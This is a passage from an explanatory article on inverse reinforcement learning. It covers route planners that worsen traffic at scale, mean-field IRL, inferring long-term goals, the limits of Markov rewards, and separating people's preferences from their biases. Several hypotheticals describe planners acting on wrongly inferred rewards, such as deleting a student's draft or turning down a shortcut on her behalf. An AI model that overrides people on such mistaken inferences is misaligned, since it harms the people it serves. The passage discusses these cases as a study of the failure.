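The problem may never appear while a planner has few users. Suppose 30% of the drivers who don't use it take the motorway, as before. Its users then save time by taking the motorway instead of the side road, as long as there are no more than 28 of them. The advice would look good in tests with a few users but become bad as more people adopted the planner.

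Updating the travel time every day doesn't necessarily help. After everyone has spent 40 minutes on the motorway, the planner recommends the side road to all of them. The empty motorway would then take 10 minutes, so the planner sends everyone back. *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020) finds a related problem in a mathematical model, where traffic can start to oscillate if drivers respond instantly to congestion by changing route at the next junction. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, study a model that does settle down, but depending on how many drivers use the app, some of the traffic may fail to get through and instead build up where the trips begin.

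The most detailed evidence comes from *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), which simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. The share of cars following a service rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, while the other cars took a slightly randomised version of the fastest route. At full adoption in heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use fell by about 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome.

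The effect on emissions depended on the city. In Rome's heavy traffic, CO₂ emissions first fell as adoption rose, but with four of the services they ended up higher than with no navigation, by as much as 9.1% for Bing Maps. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest this is because the services moved Milan's drivers onto major roads that had little traffic, whereas Rome's major roads were already busy. A TomTom option designed to save fuel followed much the same pattern as the others, so routing each car to save fuel didn't guarantee lower total emissions.

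These simulations resemble the planner that trusts the 19-minute figure, because the researchers asked the services for routes on future dates. The recommendations therefore reflected typical traffic and couldn't respond to jams in the simulation. Live services could respond, so the results may exaggerate the harm those services do, though the oscillation model suggests that fast responses can cause problems too. The simulations show what happens when many cars follow similar advice, whether a programmer wrote the objective or an algorithm inferred it, but they don't involve IRL itself.

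### Inferring rewards from a crowd

A planner with many users needs a model of how other drivers will respond. For large populations, mean-field games provide one by replacing individual drivers with a distribution over states, such as the share of cars on each road. In equilibrium, each driver's policy is optimal given the distribution, and the distribution results from everyone following that policy. In the two-road example, 50 cars use the motorway at equilibrium. Mean-field IRL starts from behaviour at an equilibrium and infers the reward that would produce it.

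An early approach treated the whole population as one decision-maker that maximises average reward. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this gives biased rewards unless the individuals are fully cooperating. In the two-road example, suppose an observer sees 50 cars on the motorway and assumes that a central controller put them there to minimise total cost. One more car would add $10 + 0.6 \times 50 = 40$ minutes to the total, compared with 25 on the side road. The observer has to conclude that each motorway trip has a hidden benefit worth 15 minutes, although the drivers care only about time.

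This imaginary benefit leads to bad plans when conditions change. If an improvement cuts the side-road trip to 20 minutes, drivers will settle into a pattern with about 33 cars on the motorway. A controller that counts the 15-minute benefit would send about 42 cars that way, and their trips would take 22.5 minutes, 2.5 minutes longer than the side road.

Chen and colleagues instead infer the reward of an individual who takes the distribution as given. In their simulations with competing agents, this recovered the reward better than the population-level method and worked better when the dynamics changed. The two roads are a counterexample to their claim that a unique equilibrium is the best outcome for the population, since the only equilibrium has 50 cars on the motorway and the best outcome has 25. Showing that the equilibrium is unique therefore doesn't justify the population-level method.

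The flow constraint has a slightly different role in these methods because the transition probabilities depend on the distribution. Anahtarci and colleagues hold the distribution at its observed value while they fit the reward, and require the inferred policy to reproduce it. Holding the distribution fixed is reasonable for explaining past behaviour, but a planner has to let it change to avoid repeating the mistake of relying on the 19-minute figure.

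Mean-field IRL usually assumes steady behaviour as well. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) removes the discount factor, so the flow constraint simply requires the share of time in each state to equal the rate of arrivals there. The demonstrations must come from an equilibrium that doesn't change over time. The method also assumes that traffic settles into a single long-run pattern under every policy and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. A daily rush hour violates the first condition, and adding the time of day to the state would violate the second by introducing a cycle. The version with separate periods avoids this but has the drawbacks described above.

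A model of other drivers also needs to predict travel times at traffic levels that nobody has observed. The 19-minute trips with 30 cars fit $10 + 0.3x$, but they also fit $16 + 0.1x$. Under the second formula, the equilibrium has 90 cars on the motorway. If a planner sent 90 cars there and the first formula were true, each trip would take 37 minutes. Telling the two formulas apart requires observing the motorway with a different number of cars.

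Even a planner with the right formula and the right reward for each driver has to decide what to aim for, and which drivers should take the slower road. The average trip is shortest with 25 cars on the motorway, but the other 75 drivers then have trips 7.5 minutes longer than those 25, and many would switch if they could. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services optimise each request separately because a service can't make drivers comply or predict whether they will.

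## What do inferred rewards miss about long-term plans?

The driver in the jam was on the motorway because it led to the office. An observer who wrongly inferred from her time there that she liked it could correct the error by using the right travel times. Longer plans are harder to recognise, because a person may spend months on something she dislikes for the sake of one day at the end.

### Ninety-nine dull days

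In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to accomplish an important goal on day 100. Suppose she is studying for an exam. A model in which she enjoys dull work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the exam can predict all 100, but only if its other details are right. If 95 days of study are enough in that model, it wrongly predicts four days off, and its accuracy falls to 96%.

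Many IRL algorithms compare rewards by the probability they give to the recorded actions. Suppose the enjoyment model gives dull work a probability of 99% every day. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole record is then

$$99\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01 \approx -5.6.$$

A model that predicts the exam with certainty but gives each day of study a probability $p$ scores $99 \ln p$. This is lower than the enjoyment model's score if $p$ is below about 0.945, as it would be if the model predicted a day off every two weeks. The threshold rises with the length of the plan, reaching about 0.992 for 1,000 days, so a smaller error is enough to make the wrong explanation score higher.

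The wrong explanation leads to bad predictions and plans when a shortcut appears. Suppose each dull day has a true reward of −1 and passing the exam has a reward of 200, so the 99-day route totals 101. A new course then prepares students in 10 days, which raises the total to 190. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the enjoyment model would predict that she carries on with the dull work. A planner that gives each dull day a reward of +1 would turn the course down on her behalf. If she took it anyway, the planner would fill the 89 days she had saved with more dull work.

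Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right. In this example, those predictions would include what she does on day 100 and whether she keeps studying afterwards. But choosing them already requires some idea of what her goal might be.

### Would finer detail reveal the goal?

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more clues than this. Someone preparing for an exam practises old papers and spends longer on likely topics. A model that includes the exam can predict these details, so it gains a little every day. For example, if it assigns a probability of 60% rather than 50% to what she studies each day, it gains $99 \ln 1.2 \approx 18$ over the whole record, which outweighs the 5.6 in the calculation above.

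Steinhardt and Evans find the objection reasonable, but reply with an example from language modelling. Linguistic theory says that sentences have a tree structure, so researchers expected models with built-in trees to predict text better, but the most successful models treated text as little more than a sequence in which each word depends on the words before it. They suggest that the trees improved predictions only in uncommon cases, and that understanding people's plans might improve a model's predictions just as little.

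The historical point is still true, since the leading language models don't have parse trees built in. But a large neural network can learn structure that nobody built into it, so we can no longer conclude that the best predictor will ignore the underlying structure. Taxi routes are a good test of this.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next turn of taxi rides in Manhattan. The predicted turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' output contained impossible streets, and the models' route planning broke down when the researchers forced detours. Vafa and colleagues use a game to show that a high score can mean little. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000,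 and someone who picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of one of these taxi models and reached a different conclusion. They could decode 99.6% of Manhattan's intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and they found a "goal compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. They attribute the model's mistakes mainly to losing track of its position, which happens most on long rides when the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the stress test. With forced detours, the model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides.

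These results weaken Steinhardt and Evans's reply, because a model trained only to predict the next turn did learn to represent the map and the goal. But it was least reliable in rare, long situations, which hardly affect its training score. It was also given the destination at the start of each ride, whereas an observer of the student has to infer that there is an exam. The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) calls next-token accuracy a limited diagnostic and reports that another objective produced a map closer to the real streets.

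Even if a predictor represents a person's goal somewhere in its network, a planner can't use that goal until someone finds it and turns it into a reward. IRL is supposed to produce that reward directly, but it usually searches among models much simpler than a transformer, which makes errors like the one about the days off more likely.

### Short records of many people

An observer could learn more about plans by following one person for a long time. Econometricians call records of the same people over time panel data, and records of different people at each time repeated cross-sections. Steinhardt and Evans expect IRL to have far more short records than long ones, because many internet services log brief interactions and few people are tracked for years.

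Suppose an observer watches 100 people for one day each and sees 99 doing dull work and one taking an exam. They could be 100 people at different stages of the same plan, or 99 people who enjoy dull work and one who enjoys exams. An observer who followed one person past the exam might see her stop studying the next day, which would be strong evidence that she hadn't enjoyed studying.

Election polls have the same limitation. If a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away. Polls that survey different people before and after the speech can't distinguish these cases.

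Some companies have long records of individuals, but these records have systematic gaps. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student who reads course notes and Wikipedia online most days. The website records her reading in detail, but is less likely to record that she took the exam, passed the course and got an internship as a result. The data therefore often omit the reason she did the reading.

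Rohin Shah, who edited the series that includes the post, notes in his introduction to it that short records wouldn't be a problem if the observer had the person's entire policy. That policy would include what she would do if someone offered her a shortcut, while an ordinary record shows this only if someone does offer one. Even a complete record of one life contains few finished long-term plans. Pooling records of many lives would provide more, but it would require assuming that those people have similar goals.

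### How far ahead does the person plan?

The observer also has to assume how much the person cares about distant rewards, usually by choosing a discount factor. If each day of study has a reward of −1, a student with $\gamma = 0.99$ will start the 99 days only if passing the exam is worth at least about 170. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 99 days away loses almost all its value, so passing would have to be worth about 340,000. Some algorithms limit the size of rewards, as Ng and Russell's does, and a Bayesian prior may make huge ones very improbable. An observer who wrongly assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ may then have to conclude that the student likes studying.

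This suggests using the true discount factor whenever the observer knows it. However, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a lower one often gives better results, especially when demonstrations are scarce. Let $\gamma_0$ be the true discount factor and $\gamma$ the one used for both inference and planning. Their proof arrives at a limit on the loss of true return:

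$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $N$ is the number of recorded state–action pairs, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal with discount factor $\gamma$. The square-root term measures the error in the inferred reward, which shrinks with more data and grows with $\gamma$. The other term is the loss from planning too short-sightedly, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. A value of $\gamma$ somewhat below the true one might therefore be the best compromise.

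Xu and colleagues argue that a lower $\gamma$ helps because it allows fewer policies, which reduces the risk of overfitting. Their definition doesn't support this. It counts every policy that is optimal under some reward $R(s,a)$, and any policy is optimal at every $\gamma$ if only its own actions are rewarded. The count is therefore the same for every $\gamma$, and the trade-off in the formula comes only from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The upper limit is also loose. With $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss it allows for short-sightedness alone is $90R_{\max}$, when no policy could lose more than $100R_{\max}$.

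The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested Ng and Russell's linear programme and maximum entropy IRL on four tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99:

- a 10 × 10 grid with rewards at four goals;
- a 15 × 15 grid with rewards at six goals;
- a world of objects in which the reward is a linear function of the features of nearby objects;
- a similar world with a non-linear reward.

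The best discount factor $\gamma$ was below 0.99 in every task and with every amount of data. When data were limited, errors generally fell as $\gamma$ rose, then increased sharply. The observer can choose a good value using only the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues held back 20% of them, chose the discount factor that best predicted that portion, and did almost as well as if they had chosen it using the expert's actions in every state.

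The experiments measured error by counting the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's, in the same environment. This is similar to counting correctly predicted days, which favours the enjoyment model in the exam example. With plentiful data, the linear programme made few errors even at low $\gamma$, because it could match the expert's actions one step at a time. A short horizon therefore seems sensible for copying behaviour from limited data. But the experiments didn't test whether the inferred rewards led to good plans after the environment changed, and a short horizon makes distant goals harder to recognise.

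### Goals that no reward for single steps can express

So far, the person's goal has had the form that IRL looks for. Some goals don't. Suppose a driver commutes both ways and wants to take the motorway exactly once a day, but doesn't care whether she takes it in the morning or the evening. Let $m_1$ and $b_1$ be the morning rewards for the motorway and the back road, and $m_2$ and $b_2$ the evening ones. Both kinds of good day must have a higher total than both kinds of bad day, but this is impossible because

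$$(m_1+b_2)+(b_1+m_2) = (m_1+m_2)+(b_1+b_2).$$

An observer who sees her take the motorway on half the mornings and half the evenings would infer that she is indifferent between the roads. A planner that then chose a road at random for each trip would get half of her days wrong. Adding the morning's road to the evening's state would solve this if the observer knew to add it.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use an example with the same structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. They prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of paths. They also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of these sets had no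 suitable reward. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. An observer could therefore infer a reward that expresses a goal on the old roads but can't express it on the new ones.

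Attitudes to risk can cause similar errors. Suppose one road always takes 25 minutes, while another takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, an average of 20. A driver who would be late after a 30-minute trip takes the reliable road. An observer who considers only average travel times has to infer that she likes this road enough to spend 5 extra minutes on it. If the other road later takes exactly 20 minutes every day, a planner using the inferred reward will still send her on the slower road.

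Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that changing the step-by-step (Markov) rewards can't represent such caution in general. If two rewards rank all conceivable paths in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. The standard formulas for risk aversion make each extra unit of return count for less, which no Markov reward can do for every path. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the person already has. Adding the time since departure to the driver's state would help, because the reward could then penalise a late arrival.

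People also have several objectives at once. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a combination of objectives only if the combination ranks policies by a weighted sum of those objectives. Apart from some degenerate cases, this excludes following a strict order of priority or maximizing the worst-served objective. For example, a person who cares equally about her health and her friendships may want to give time to whichever has had less, so her best choice depends on what she has done before.

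No reward, even one that depends on the whole past, can express the goal of maximizing the expected return of the worst-served objective. Suppose one plan has expected returns of 1 for health and 0 for friendships, and another has the reverse. The worst-served objective gets 0 under either plan. Choosing between the plans with a coin toss gives both objectives an expected return of 0.5, so the coin toss meets the goal better than either plan. But with a single reward, the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the two plans' expected returns, so it can't exceed both.

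Skalse and Abate also consider goals about what a person could do, such as always being able to return to the start. A driver may choose a house because it has two roads to the office, even if she always uses the same one. An observer might infer that she likes the neighbourhood. If one of the roads closed permanently, the house would lose what she valued about it, but the inferred reward wouldn't change. In any particular environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies correctly for such a goal, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible.

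These results concern the ranking of all policies. A learner can still copy a single deterministic stationary policy, because rewarding only that policy's actions makes it optimal.

One way to defend rewards is to let them depend on everything that has happened so far. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a reward exists whenever a person's preferences satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice. The reward for each event is the change it makes to the utility of the history. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom. It implies that putting the same event before two possible futures can weaken the person's preference between them but never reverse it. The driver who wants one motorway trip a day violates this, because her morning choice determines which road she prefers in the evening.

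However, rewards that depend on history are hard to learn. Twenty choices between two roads can produce more than a million histories, and most will never appear in the data. Another option is to use several rewards at once. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), some list of Markov rewards can always characterise a set of acceptable deterministic policies. An observer would then have to infer more rewards and learn how the person combines them.

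### Demonstrators who are still learning

Behaviour can also change because a person is learning. Suppose a newcomer divides her first 20 commutes evenly between the motorway and the back road, finds the motorway faster, and takes it on the next 20. An observer who assumes a stationary policy sees the motorway on 75% of mornings and, at $\beta = 1$, infers a preference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. That estimate doesn't capture her initial ignorance or match her later choices.

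*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models such a demonstrator. She starts by estimating every action's value at zero, updates her estimates after each attempt, and chooses actions by applying the Boltzmann rule to her current estimates. For each candidate reward, the observer calculates how her estimates would have changed and how probable her next choices would then have been. The observer then uses these probabilities to update the probability of each reward, as in Bayesian IRL.

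Someone still learning how an environment works can reveal more about her preferences than someone who already knows. In Giles and Chan's simplest example, one action leads to an apple and another to a banana, but with probability $\varepsilon$ the outcomes are swapped. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the choice of action makes no difference, so a demonstrator who knows this reveals nothing about which fruit she prefers. A learner's first choice also reveals nothing, but she then tends to repeat an action that gave her the fruit she likes and to switch after getting the other. An observer who sees the fruit can infer her preference from this pattern. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the informed demonstrator reveals more.

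By watching a demonstrator learn, an observer can even distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. Giles and Chan built four such rewards for an environment with four states and three actions. A stationary demonstrator behaved identically under all of them, but with $\beta = 5$ the learner's behaviour allowed the observer to identify the true one. The courier with two possible contracts shows why. After his first delivery, he might estimate that delivering is worth 10 under one contract and 6 under the other, and that anything he hasn't tried is worth 0, so he is more likely to deliver again under the first contract. This difference in behaviour disappears once he has learned the value of every action.

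In a 5 × 5 grid with slippery squares and 25 possible rewards, the learner was more informative than the stationary demonstrator when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$), but less informative when choices were more reliable ($\beta = 10$). With $\beta = 2$, an observer who mistook a learner for a stationary demonstrator, or the reverse, gave the true reward a probability only slightly above the 4% expected by chance, even after 181 demonstrations. Assuming the wrong details of the learning process did much less harm in most cases, as long as the observer allowed for learning.

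The errors were largest in the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. This is feasible for a robot task, but not for a career or a marriage.

The demonstrators in these experiments were all simulations with textbook learning rules and fixed rewards. People may also be learning what they like. Giles and Chan give the example of someone who doesn't know how much she enjoys a kind of music until she tries it. If she moves from jazz to folk, the observer has to decide whether she has discovered an existing preference or her tastes have changed.

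## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes?

Some mistakes disappear with practice, but others last. People put off tasks they care about, misjudge how long things take, and smoke for decades while wishing they could stop. If an observer treats such behaviour as evidence of what people want, a planner using the inferred reward will help them do more of it. The observer therefore has to separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it.

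### One policy, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, but not $p$ or $R$. They assume that the observer knows the entire policy and the dynamics, so that any failure to infer the reward can't be due to a lack of data. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

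Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, because we can choose a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. There are also less artificial pairs. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward the way $p$ would treat its opposite, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises the opposite reward.

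Here are five explanations for why the commuter always takes the motorway, each with the road a machine would choose for her if it maximised the reward in that explanation.

| How she chooses | Her reward | Machine's choice before the roadworks | Machine's choice after the roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises return | −1 per step | Motorway | Back road |
| Minimises return | +1 per step | Back road | Motorway |
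| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in her old policy, 0 for others | Motorway | Motorway |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in her old policy, 0 for others | Back road | Back road |
| Follows the same policy under any reward | 0 everywhere | Either | Either |

All five fit her behaviour before the roadworks, but between them they support every possible combination of advice. Watching her after the roadworks could rule out some of them, but not the one in which she minimises return, because a perfect minimiser of the opposite reward switches roads whenever a maximiser of the original does. But when the observer knew the behavioural model, a second environment was enough to reveal the commuter's reward for a step on the motorway.

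A cautious machine can't avoid the problem either. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret. If the machine chooses once between two roads with rewards between −1 and 1, its regret can be as high as 2. Tossing a coin limits its expected regret to 1, and no policy guarantees less.

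### Simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

A planner that ignores its reward seems contrived, so one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair.
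2. Add a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward. The program now outputs the policy.
3. Add another short instruction that turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a reward of zero and the planner $p_\pi$ that always returns $\pi$.
4. The degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest compatible pair by at most a constant $c$, the cost of the added instructions.

Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward is also a short instruction, so

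$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; \min_{p(R)=\pi} K(p,R) + c, \qquad \big|K(-p,-R) - K(p,R)\big| \;\le\; c.$$

The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. It should be small in ordinary languages, where finding the best action takes little more than a loop. But someone could invent a language in which the intended pair has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long code. The result therefore applies only to languages in which $c$ is small, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

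Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that the pair we would actually endorse is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in every situation. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the amount people are willing to pay for goods shifts with the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when a researcher argues with them. A particular judgment about someone's biases therefore contains information that her policy doesn't.

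The theorem alone still allows a simplicity prior to get the sign right, but this conjecture, if true, would make the prior reject the intended pair. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, the maximiser is still about 1,000 times as probable as the minimiser, which is consistent with the theorem when $c$ is at least 10. But if the intended pair is 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one, the odds against it are $2^{1000}$ to 1.

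### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion informally in 2015, using what he called the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considered the problem far from solved even with these advantages.

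A table of what a commuter would do in every situation would show whether she takes the back road only when she has a parcel to drop off, and what she would say if asked why. But if she takes it whenever she is in a bad mood, the table wouldn't show whether she values the quiet or is making a mistake she would rather avoid.

Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her errors to determine which parts of her behaviour to discard. Machine learning normally selects models by how well they predict, but this can't help when every candidate predicts perfectly, as the five explanations of the commuter do.

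He also doubts that listing the ways people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour in full. Asking what the brain optimises may not help, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by human values. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company.

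### A paper put off until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans simulate what happens when the observer is wrong about the kind of errors a person makes. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, with a reward of −1, or wait, with a reward of 0. After working, she receives a reward $R$ for the finished task, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows everything except $R$ and how Alice makes decisions. She waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

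A rational person would work on the first day or not at all, since waiting only adds to the penalty. One observer assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise of unknown size. After Alice has waited six days, this observer is very confident that $R$ is less than 1, meaning the task isn't worth the effort. When she finally does the work, the observer's estimate of $R$ rises again, but only to slightly above its starting value. Her choices now look almost random, so they are weak evidence of what she wants.

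Another observer allows for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. This observer never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the task.

A small calculation shows why. Let $k = 1$ and $R = 2.5$, let the reward arrive the day after the work, and ignore the tiny penalty. Alice's options look like this to her:

- working today is worth $-1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$;
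- working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.5/3 \approx 0.33$;
- working in two days is worth $-1/3 + 2.5/4 \approx 0.29$.

She decides to work tomorrow. The next day the numbers are the same, so she puts it off again. On the ninth day she will get nothing unless she works, so she does. Any $R$ between 2 and 3 produces this pattern. A planner that relied on the other observer's estimate after six days would advise her to abandon a task worth two and a half times the effort.

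An observer who allows for one bias can still be misled by another. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who explains her late nights by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys them, and a planner could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

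### The smoker who would carry on

Alice's values would show up in other situations. For example, she might accept an earlier deadline if offered one. Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health effects or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both accurately predict his choices across a wide range of real and hypothetical situations. Even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations, a standard IRL algorithm couldn't find his true values.

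People use what they know about addiction to choose between the two theories. Steinhardt and Evans expect that a good assistant wouldn't offer Bob cigarettes at random moments, and they don't think this imposes someone else's values on him.

One response is to give more weight to choices people make after reflection, for instance after consulting experts or trying each option for a while. If those choices reliably express a person's values, predicting them would be enough. But somebody has to decide what counts as good reflection, since a person could think for a long time and remain in denial.

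### Building known errors into the model

When researchers know which errors to expect, they can build them into the model of how a person plans. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In its example, someone is looking for lunch, and the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop. A "naive" discounter sets out for the cafe without foreseeing that the donuts will tempt her once she is close, and ends up eating donuts. A "sophisticated" discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer route.

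Their algorithm calculates the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs, type and strength of discounting, and noise. In one test, the walker ate donuts on two occasions and took the detour to the cafe on a third. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. A model without discounting inferred that she preferred donuts, and could explain the detour only as noise. Of 50 people shown the same three walks, 54% thought she preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so their judgements are also compatible with an even split.

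The detour has other explanations. If a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, she may have set out for it without knowing that and settled for the cafe. When people wrote their own explanations, the three most common kinds were also the three that the algorithm rated highest. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both people's explanations and the algorithm's ratings.

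The results depend on a definition of preference that doesn't come from the data. Evans and colleagues count the undiscounted value of each meal as the walker's preference and her discounting as a bias. Someone else could count her craving at the shop door as the real preference and the detour as the mistake. Agreement with human judges is useful evidence that the algorithm's assumptions about temptation match theirs, but it doesn't show that those assumptions are correct.

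Failed plans can also be evidence of a person's goal if the model expects people to plan imperfectly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again, so its algorithm can infer a goal from actions that don't achieve it.

### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner. They trained a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. To infer a reward, the algorithm then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the output matches the demonstrator's policy.

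Behavior alone can't separate a demonstrator's preferences from their mistakes, so telling them apart requires further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two additional assumptions separately. The first was that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward on some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how the demonstrator plans. The second was that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In that case, a neural network that models the demonstrator's planning first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. Training then adjusts the planning model and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behavior.

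The tests used 8,000 demonstrations on random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or penalised squares. The simulated demonstrators included optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and naive and sophisticated discounters, each with and without random noise. The researchers planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured each plan's true return as a percentage of the maximum.

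| Method | Average over all demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimality | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner with a fixed model | 71.9% | 98.1% |

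The learned planner was almost useless without the starting assumption, as expected from the impossibility result. With either assumption, learning did better on average than a network with a fixed model.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their averages suggest a conclusion more favourable to learned planners. The exact planner did better with an optimal demonstrator (98.1%) and with the noise-free discounters (96–97%), but it averaged only 71.9% over all demonstrators, well below the learned planners. An exact planner with a fixed model therefore seems better when its assumptions are nearly right, and a learned one when the observer has little idea what errors to expect.

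Real people may be harder to learn from than these demonstrators. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a person's biases may differ between kinds of task, which would violate the assumption that she plans the same way in all of them.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Irrational behaviour can be better evidence of a person's preferences than rational behaviour if the observer has the right model of the irrationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated many biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. An optimist, for example, exaggerates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person looks only a few steps ahead. In small random environments with 64 possible rewards, every type of bias except one, at some strength, let the observer infer the reward more accurately than perfect rationality did. The exception was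 a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

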